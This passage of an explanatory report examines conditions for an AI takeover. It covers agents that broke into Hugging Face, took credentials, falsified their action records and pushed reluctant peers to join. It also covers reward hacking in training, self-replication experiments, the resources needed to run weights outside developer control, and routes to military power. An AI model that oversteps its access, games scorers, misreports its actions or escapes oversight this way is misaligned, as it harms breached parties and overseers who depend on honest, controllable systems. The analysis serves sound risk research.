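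The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning that 100 agents wrote around the time they joined the attack, during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the AI's labels carefully.

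That broader interest comes closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom would predict, because the agents were gathering access that might prove useful for many purposes, often without clearly explaining how it would help. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued information and credentials that could benefit the whole group. One wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The group's main project was still to beat the scorer, though.

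Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Several agents volunteered for experiments that might end their runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that protects itself because it cannot finish its task once it stops running should not do this. Some of the volunteers had concluded that their own task was already lost, and others gave in to pressure from fellow agents. Wijk and colleagues also quote three agents that lost access to Hugging Face. One considered obtaining a new credential but decided to wait, another assumed that the service was overloaded, and a third told the board that its credential no longer worked. The evidence about resistance to being switched off is weak, because most of the agents stopped without warning.

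Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined it. OpenAI describes one that hesitated over causing unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents did keep to some limits. For example, when one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another told it not to do so without explicit consent.

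At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained false entries. The false entries investigators found were small tests. In every case they saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people, although a person reading the records could also have been misled.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached these findings in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them. This included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The evidence about motives is mostly what the agents wrote, which may not fully explain their behaviour.

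### How training can produce a drive

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever scores well. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but its tools could not set one. It took control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

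OpenAI found in a retrospective review that both this kind of probing and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents learn to work together. It had also trained the model to be persistent.

This weakens Pinker's argument. AI systems have not undergone natural selection, but reinforcement learning is also a selection process, and in this case it favoured getting around limits and seizing useful tools. LeCun may be right that engineers have no reason to build in such a drive, but training can strengthen a drive that nobody chose to build in.

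The same history supports Pinker and LeCun in another respect. The behaviour depended on how people had built and trained the system, so people may be able to change it. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. However, the test was designed around a failure that OpenAI already knew about.

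### Poor engineering or a wider problem?

Some experts objected to headlines about AI going "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the system cheated to do what OpenAI had asked. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the company, saying in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She argued that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful.

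OpenAI's own account supports much of the criticism of its engineering. Staff had seen warning signs since May, and the company had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking", saying that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents. The restrictions were clearly inadequate, but the transcripts contradict his rejection of those words. The task instructions allowed agents to use only one intended flaw, and agents discussed at length how to get around that rule.

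OpenAI said in a September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

If one company's carelessness were the only cause, other developers' models should behave better under similar conditions, but there is a hint that they do not. Wijk and colleagues say that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, citing a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. But leaving messages is much less serious than breaking into a company, so this is weak evidence that other developers' agents would have joined such an attack.

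The behaviour appeared in more than one test and more than one model at OpenAI. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research task used other people's access to Hugging Face to set up a small web application there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was linked to the July attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to an OpenAI service, although they had help from material that earlier agents had left behind.

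Other outsiders were affected less than Hugging Face. From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored credentials and other material in a customer's account on another online service, but OpenAI found no evidence of wider effects on that service. Modal confirmed that the break-in at its customer's application had not compromised its platform. In its September update, OpenAI still called the Hugging Face attack the most severe activity of this kind it had identified from its models.

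The OpenAI cases point to a common tendency to keep going past limits. They do not show an AI trying to rule anyone or seeking power for its own sake. Even the Hugging Face agents, which gathered far more access than their tasks allowed, mostly justified it by saying it might help them beat the scorer.

### "More than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity in late August, she said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her starting point was the known cases of AI cheating from six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent that altered a test so its program would pass, or opened a file of answers. By July, more than a thousand agents were cooperating on projects that outlasted individual agents.

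Her figure is a judgement about distance, not a probability, and covers the scale of the misbehaviour, the cooperation between agents, the ambition of their aims and their deceptiveness. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She thought they would probably be capable of setting one up within six months, though she was not predicting a takeover in that time. She also thought that control of the company might eventually lead to control of states.

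There is no scale for checking the 50% estimate, and progress on these four traits may not continue at the same rate. The estimate also assumes the agents' aims will change, which has not yet happened. Cotra acknowledged that the agents had made little effort to hide from people, but thought they could easily have done so if they had been concerned about human investigators. This has not been tested, and METR's earlier work inside AI companies had found that agents were poor at surviving an active investigation.

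Her argument against relying on containment is stronger. She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will look for new holes. Better engineering could have stopped the July attack, but the agents would still have had the same reasons to attempt it.

Whether an AI seeks power for its own sake or only as a means may not matter for a takeover. But the July agents were aiming for a good test score, which gave them no further reason to control anyone once the test was over. A takeover attempt would need an aim that outlasts the task and conflicts with human control, and neither OpenAI's account nor the independent investigation identified one. The closest was the agents' shift from their own assignments to the needs of the group, because the group's projects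 could continue after any one agent had stopped.

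## How much does an AI depend on people and data centres to keep running?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's chips, and many of them stopped without warning. An AI that tried to take control would have to survive such interruptions, which is the third condition for a takeover. It could copy itself as easily as any other software can be copied, but each copy would need equipment that people build, power and repair.

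### What a running model needs

A model that nobody is running is only a file of weights. To run it, a program loads the weights into the memory of one or more chips, which calculate the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the weights are too large for one chip, several chips must share them and exchange results quickly, so the chips are usually placed close together. An agent also needs a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

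| What the AI needs | How it might get it | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and harness | Copy the files, or download a public model | Guard private weights |
| Chips with enough memory | Rent them, or break into someone's server | Make, install and replace chips |
| Electricity and cooling | Use what the building already has | Run power stations, mend lines, service pumps and fans |
| A network | Use the server's connection | Repair cables and routers |
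| Payment | Earn money, steal it or use another customer's account | Check identities and query unusual bills |
| Spare parts and, over the years, new chips | Order them from suppliers | Mine materials, run factories, deliver and fit parts |

Much of the power and maintenance an AI needs comes with a rented server. The owner of the building pays for the electricity and sends a technician when a fan fails, usually without knowing what the customer is running. A hidden AI could therefore depend on many people without any of them agreeing to help it.

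### Could a frontier model run outside its developer's control?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the most capable AI models "require massive data centers just to run them" and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them (Ortutay, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, says an AI could still approach a cloud provider and start running on hardware that its developer does not control. Either the AI would pay the bill or the people paying would not know it was there, and it could then hack more hardware or find more money.

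A rough calculation helps to test both views. Leading developers generally do not publish the sizes of their models, so suppose that a frontier model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and that each takes up one byte. The weights then fill about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and more of it when many agents share the same copy. Two standard servers with eight chips each would provide 1,280 gigabytes, leaving 280 for working memory.

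The estimate agrees with a real case. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a public model with 122 billion parameters. Its weights took up about 119 gigabytes, and it ran on two 80-gigabyte chips.

One copy of the imagined frontier model would thus need only two servers. At full load they would draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as ten electric heaters. The massive data centre Thickstun describes better fits what a company needs to serve millions of customers, or to run tens of thousands of agents as OpenAI did in July. He is right that ordinary computers would not be enough. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 2% of the weights.

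Suitable chips are scarcer than laptops, but Nvidia has sold millions with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, and one million would be enough for about 77,000 copies of the weights. Large cloud companies and AI developers hold most of these chips. They are the owners best able to notice a strange workload, but customers constantly use their chips for work the companies do not inspect closely. No public register records where every chip is, so nobody outside these companies can say how many are poorly guarded.

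Smaller companies rent chips too. Air and colleagues, who used machines from three providers in four countries for one experiment, put the price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, the 16 chips in the illustration would cost roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a day, or $350,000 to $560,000 a year. A criminal group could afford that, but it is less clear whether an AI could earn it. Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in the trial described earlier, and its $5,000 budget would have kept the imagined model running for only three to five days.

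Aguirre's scenario also omits the difficult step of getting the agent's weights out of its developer's systems. Until it does so, an agent that rents a server still depends on its developer, which can cut it off. Sending 1,000 gigabytes at one gigabit per second, a fast office connection, would take more than two hours. Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signs defenders can look for, but add that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI.

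The shortage of machines is therefore a weaker safeguard than Thickstun suggests. For a private frontier model, the stronger obstacles are getting the weights past the developer's security and then keeping the copies hidden. The first obstacle doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

### Tests of self-replication

Thickstun said he would find these fears more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that such models could copy themselves onto other systems. Researchers have been collecting such evidence for several years.

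In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divided self-replication by an AI into four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting them to run on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while evading human control. AISI's *RepliBench* tests each ability separately, using 20 families of tasks in all. Given ten attempts, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the families, but in only nine on the hardest versions. The models could navigate cloud providers' websites and make cryptocurrency payments. They never passed the kind of identity check that banks use, and they struggled to set up lasting deployments or to get weights past realistic defences.

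AISI designed the tests so that failure would be more informative than success, because a model that cannot do the individual steps probably cannot complete the whole process, while one that can do every step might still fail to combine them. Air and colleagues cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as showing that scores on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

In May 2026, Air and her colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told an agent to break into a server, take its login details and install a working model there, all without human help. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that GPT and Claude had to install Qwen instead, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release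 those models' files.

| Model | Working copies | Runs without a refusal | Success rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 36 | 6% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 36 | 81% | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 47 | 0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 36 | 33% | 46 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 | 47 | 19% | 77 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 | 48 | 33% | 11 |

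The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting them would cut GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to about 15%. But refusals are a poor safeguard for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

The researchers gave the smallest model in the table, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The servers had different security flaws, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

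Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour, one would become about a thousand in ten hours, provided they could find enough suitable servers. The experiment did not test whether they could, because the researchers gave the agent the address of each target. They also planted one simple flaw in each target and left out the defences that a real company would probably have. They think the main bottleneck would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right chips, since few servers exposed to the internet have such chips.

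Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, nonetheless warned that the time was not far off when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports his warning alongside the view of a sceptic who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". The sceptic's objection is fair for the breaking in, but applies less to the copying, which was the new part of the work. The chain also addresses part of the doubt Thickstun raised four months later, though a model that fits on one chip is not one of the "smart versions" he had in mind.

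### Could it manage without a data centre?

Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), have since suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. The number of copies might take days to double, but there would be no central machine to switch off.

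Their experiments tested parts of this idea separately. In one, a model with nine billion parameters had to get another small model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. In another, the researchers themselves divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 TV boxes. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the study, the boxes cost $55 each and had four gigabytes of memory. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take 43 minutes. The report also cites the researchers' estimate that two million hijacked boxes would do the work of about 40 H100 chips.

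The last experiment tested spreading. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, had to place a model with eight billion parameters on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Handing down notes about earlier technical problems raised the success rate of deployments from 45% to as much as 84%.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, and that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge both limits and treat the result as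 an upper bound on success in the real world.

Kurtzer is right that nothing in the study copied itself. The warning depends on a forecast that models small enough for cheap devices will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even if they do, they would have to break into protected devices, and they would run very slowly once there. Copies of them might be a lasting nuisance, but they could not do the planning a takeover requires unless small models became far more capable.

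None of these tests shows a frontier model taking its own weights past a developer's defences, finding machines for itself and keeping its copies running while people hunt for them. The failures in RepliBench are too old to show that current models could not do it. In Palisade's test, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which was released nine months later.

The tests also measure what models can do when told to replicate, not what they do unprompted. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but that another research group found more than half of the models it tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of that sort, in which an agent has to keep a service available while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it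 down. The agent may copy itself simply because that is the obvious way to do the job, much as the agents in July broke into systems to get a good score.

### Work that still needs human hands

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that even an AI that escaped and had plenty of machines would need people to keep them running. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, May 2023), he points out that electricity, mobile networks and online services look automatic but depend on large staffs who constantly fix what breaks. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he writes, the internet would soon stop, and so would any superintelligent AI connected to it.

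Lee saw few if any robots with the dexterity to mend overhead power lines or underground fibre cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Robots also break down and need people to repair them. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises a stronger version of this point, which Lee had made that year. He argued that robots able to build and fix all the world's machines would be so complex that they would need more robots to service them, and so on without end.

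Robots might not need an endless chain of other robots to repair them, because they could repair one another if they were versatile enough, as doctors treat other doctors. But to stop depending on people, they would have to be able to make every part they used, including their own chips. Lee conceded that capable robots might do a large share of physical work within a few decades.

Some of his list is out of date. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so driving no longer always needs a person. Repairing cables, power lines and servers is harder to automate, because each fault is different and often in an awkward place. Indirect evidence suggests that robots had not taken over such work by June 2026. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), lists the limited supply of electricians and other skilled workers who can build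 data centres among the constraints on the AI race. AI companies have a strong incentive to replace scarce electricians with machines, and could afford to if suitable machines were for sale.

Readers of Lee's essay objected that an AI could do remote jobs and use the wages to hire workers in cities it would never visit. Lee replied in the Understanding AI comments that large projects attract attention. A big factory usually needs a permit, local officials will want to meet the chief executive, and skilled employees will work out what they are making. He was writing about factories for killer robots, but a secret chip factory would be hard to hide for the same reasons.

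On everyday maintenance, the readers' argument is stronger than Lee's. Keeping a rented server running takes only an ordinary contract and someone to pay the bill. A technician can replace a faulty part without meeting the customer or sharing the customer's aims. Lee thought an AI would need co-conspirators who kept its secret for months or years, but that is true only of some plans.

### Surviving for weeks and surviving without people

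How much an AI needs people depends on how long it has to keep running. If each chip had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, and a copy of the trillion-parameter model stopped when any of its 13 chips failed, the copy would have a 90% chance of running for four weeks without a repair. It would have about a 25% chance of lasting a year and a one-in-a-million chance of lasting ten. The failure rate is invented, but any realistic rate would give the same pattern. Spare machines and copies elsewhere would keep the AI running longer, but only while working chips remained.

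An AI could run for a few weeks without anyone's deliberate help if the electricity stayed on and nobody found it. Its long-term dependence on repairs would therefore do little to protect people from a plan that needed only a short burst of activity, such as an attack on computer networks. To run for several years, it would need a steady supply of replacement machines, which it could rent or steal as long as people kept making them.

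Surviving without people would be far harder. Backup generators stop when their fuel runs out unless someone delivers more. Power stations need staff and spare parts. Replacing worn-out chips takes factories that cost billions of dollars each and lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Ferguson counts both among the limits on AI today. Supplying them takes mines, chemical plants, ports and roads. An AI that killed or disabled most people in 2026 would destroy what it needs to keep running.

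For now, an AI's dependence on people rules out a takeover in which machines replace people and carry on alone, unless the AI does not need to survive afterwards. But an AI might still rule over people who keep working. Human rulers also depend on farmers, engineers and electricians, and some have still ruled by force. The workers could strike or sabotage the machines, so the AI would have to keep millions of them at their jobs through payment, deception or fear.

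## Could AI systems overcome governments and armed forces?

An AI could rule by fear only if it could carry out its threats and armed forces could not stop it. Overcoming armed resistance is therefore the fourth condition for a takeover. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now works at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is much harder than many AI safety researchers assume.

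Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that recent break-ins by AI agents are a serious concern. He also sees large and immediate dangers in poorly controlled military AI. But he doubts that the break-ins are early steps towards an AI that overthrows governments by force. Such an AI would have to want hard power and be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He describes three routes, which an AI could combine:

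- It takes control of existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that armed forces have already handed over to AI.
- It makes its own weapons, by building automated factories, taking over existing ones or persuading people to do the manufacturing.
- It gets armed forces not to fight, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous that resistance seems too risky.

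### Seizing existing weapons

The United States has more than two million troops, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. It keeps some of these forces at about 750 bases abroad. Steckler points out that this equipment is generally guarded, needs people to operate it and is not connected to the internet. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control over the internet and the power grid.

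His claim is about the equipment itself. Helicopters also need fuel deliveries, spare parts and orders, and an attack on computers could interrupt all three. That might stop an army from fighting well, but it would not give the AI control of the army's weapons.

Drones look easier to steal, but people still fly most of them, and the AI they carry is narrow software, not a frontier model. An AI that broke into the control software would also need people to launch the drones. Someone must switch on a small first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers through an onboard camera, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults.

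The US military would have to replace much of its arsenal before the arsenal became vulnerable to this kind of theft. Steckler thinks that would take a long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August, provides more evidence. Steckler wrote both works, so the study is not an independent check on his argument, but it draws on interviews with defence officials, Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. It groups the barriers to military AI under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

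One of its main examples is the Replicator Initiative, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Officials who worked on the programme blamed bureaucracy. The money came through the individual services, which insisted on their usual contracts, and two offices shared responsibility for buying the Switchblade.

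Other writers also report slow adoption. Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that nobody at the Pentagon would know a revolution in office automation was under way. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes integration as the real test of innovation. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, warns against treating technical breakthroughs as if governments had already adopted them.

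Ukraine is a harder test of Steckler's argument because a country fighting for survival has less patience with bureaucracy. Ukraine has cut the time for testing and approving new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and it uses about 9,000 drones a day. In his Carnegie study, Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Yet every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Even under the pressure of war, Ukraine has not built a force that an AI could command by taking over its software.

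Steckler concedes that total war with a country as strong as China would lower most of the barriers in the United States. Political leaders would spend more, testers would accept more risk, and officers would have a stronger reason to use the new systems, though factories and supply chains would take longer to change. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that militaries may not want to remove people from decisions but may feel forced to if rivals that have done so fight faster. A long war between major powers would therefore weaken Steckler's case more than a modest improvement in AI would.

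### Building an arsenal

An AI could avoid the guards and crews by making its own weapons, but it would face the same shortages that human manufacturers already do. Chinese drones make up about 90% of the American commercial market, and American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer said building drones in the United States, where weapons makers cannot use Chinese components, costs "literally 100 times more".

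Small firms can sometimes move much faster than Replicator did. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, which has perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a contract worth only $30 million to build an attack drone called LUCAS. The company reverse engineered the Iranian Shahed drone, and American forces were using LUCAS in combat less than a year later. An AI with money and a cooperative contractor might develop a weapon at a similar speed. However, nobody yet knows how many drones SpektreWorks can produce.

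Steckler's evidence about industry also comes mainly from the United States. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and Chinese companies control much of the supply chain. An AI with influence over manufacturers in those countries would start with fewer shortages. It would still need explosives, launch crews and enough weapons to defeat armies that already have their own.

An AI that had taken over a country would also be vulnerable while it was building robots. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that this is when it would be most exposed to attack from abroad, and suggests that it build quickly and hide the work at first. But the work would be difficult to hide because, as Timothy Lee points out, big factories attract attention. Foreign air forces could bomb an arms industry as soon as they understood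 its purpose.

### Getting people to stand down or change sides

An AI might not need weapons if it could influence the people who control them. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, retells a scenario by the science writer Stuart Ritchie in which an AI with no body persuades, bribes or blackmails people in positions of trust. Many refuse, but enough comply. When governments finally send troops against it, the AI warns that rogue officers with access to nuclear weapons will destroy a city. Ritchie cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that criminals already steal, extort and bribe entirely over the internet.

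Elkus replies that people are much less cooperative than this. He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the many difficulties that disrupt a plan in practice. Vladimir Putin had an army, a secret service and networks of agents in Ukraine, yet he invaded in 2022 on false information because people at each level told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus expects an AI's recruits to mislead and cheat it too.

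He admits that friction does not rule out the scenario. Human plotters face it too, and some coups succeed. An AI could also approach thousands of people at once and drop those who hesitated, but every approach creates another possible witness. If an AI recruited 50 people who understood the plan, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them did would be about 8%. People who don't know whom they are working for are less likely to give the plan away, but an officer ordered to betray the government will know that something is wrong.

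An AI could keep its role secret by governing through human leaders. The forum post on robotic infrastructure suggests that a secret adviser might suit North Korea, while the United States would need a democratic puppet. It acknowledges that coordinating this across countries would be difficult, and that the delay could let rival AIs take over elsewhere. An AI that controlled one government would still face the armed forces of all the others.

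Controlling a nuclear arsenal might deter those forces, but it would probably require human help as well. People can refuse even when their computers report an attack. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and judged it false, because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Scharre and Rodriguez discuss whether an AI in Petrov's place would have shown the same judgement. Whenever a military gives such a post to an AI, it removes a person who might refuse.

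### The path through an AI company

Ajeya Cotra's route to hard power begins inside an AI company, where agents would not have to fight anyone at first. She set it out after investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it has four steps:

1. Agents establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside the company.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, try to align those models with the group's interests, and compromise the company's security and monitoring.
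3. The company hands over more of its work, until the agents run the whole company and decide how it builds later models.
4. Governments and militaries by then "may fully depend on these systems", which would make it possible for the swarm to seize hard power.

Steckler quotes this passage as an example of a common view. He says others have described their own versions, including Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the attack with Cotra, and Carl Shulman.

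In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Cotra argues that even cautious governments might become dependent on AI, because refusing to use it would leave them exposed to everyone else's. She compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to repair them in time. Auditors may come to need it to catch faster and subtler fraud, and the public may need it to filter propaganda.

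This kind of dependence could spread without overcoming most of the barriers that Steckler describes. A military can install software without replacing its tanks, and Steckler acknowledges in the Carnegie study that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than drones. Armed forces already rely on commercial models. Elbaum (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that publicly released frontier models underpin the Pentagon's systems. If a swarm had shaped one of those models, the model could bring the swarm's hidden aims into the military's systems.

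Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* analyses a related danger, that company leaders, heads of state or military officials could give AI systems secret loyalties that would be hard to detect, then use those systems to seize power. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would also make the takeover Cotra describes harder, because a swarm that controlled one company would not automatically control its competitors' models. It would help less if the same agents had got into several companies, or if one supplier's model helped to train another's.

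The Pentagon has shown that it worries about what an AI supplier might do to its own models. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use Claude. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the designation and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute was about the company's influence, but a military that is wary of that may also be more alert to a hidden swarm of AI systems.

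Cotra's last step is the least developed. If a government needed an AI to defend its networks, the AI could threaten to stop work, let attackers in or give officials false information. But it still would not command any troops, so to use this dependence to take power, it would need large numbers of weapons that software alone could operate, or officers willing to obey it. It would therefore still face the obstacles Steckler describes, although an AI that already worked throughout a government would have far more information and access than one attacking from outside.

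### Maven and the final decision

The US military already relies heavily on AI in war. In the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven, and conclude that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting".

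Maven relied mainly on computer vision, software that identifies objects in images, before Palantir added frontier models. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, the military could process targets much faster than it struck them, so something other than targeting software was limiting the attacks.

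People still had to approve the strikes. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls this wording deliberately loose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

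A person can approve a decision without examining it properly. If 20 officers, each working a twelve-hour shift, had to review 5,000 targets a day between them, each would have less than three minutes per target. Central Command is not known to have worked this way, but the example shows why human approval could become less meaningful as the number of targets grows, unless the number of reviewers grows too.

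An American airstrike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so Maven's part in the strike remains uncertain.

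Another incident came close to involving a nuclear power. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) cites a September CNN story about an AI-assisted intelligence report, which wrongly said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American aircraft were apparently in the air, preparing to attack the ship, before human intelligence caught the mistake. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) complains that the technology industry is neglecting this real danger because it is preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays.

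That happened without an AI seizing any weapons. A model that intended to cause a war might do it by inventing evidence, and pilots would carry out orders they believed to be lawful. But starting a war is much easier than winning control of the countries that fight it. People also discovered the error, though late, and a deliberate deception would have to survive their checks repeatedly.

Those checks may be getting weaker. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff and 80% to the budget of its weapons-testing office. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Slow procurement may delay the spread of dangerous systems, but nobody designed it to protect against an AI, and American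 leaders are trying to speed it up.

*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that American strategic air power failed against Iran even with help from AI. The United States had aircraft, bombs and crews as well as the AI system Maven, and still struggled to turn thousands of strikes into the political result it wanted. An AI trying to rule by force would have the same problem, and it would start without the aircraft, bombs and crews.

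### Do the obstacles multiply?

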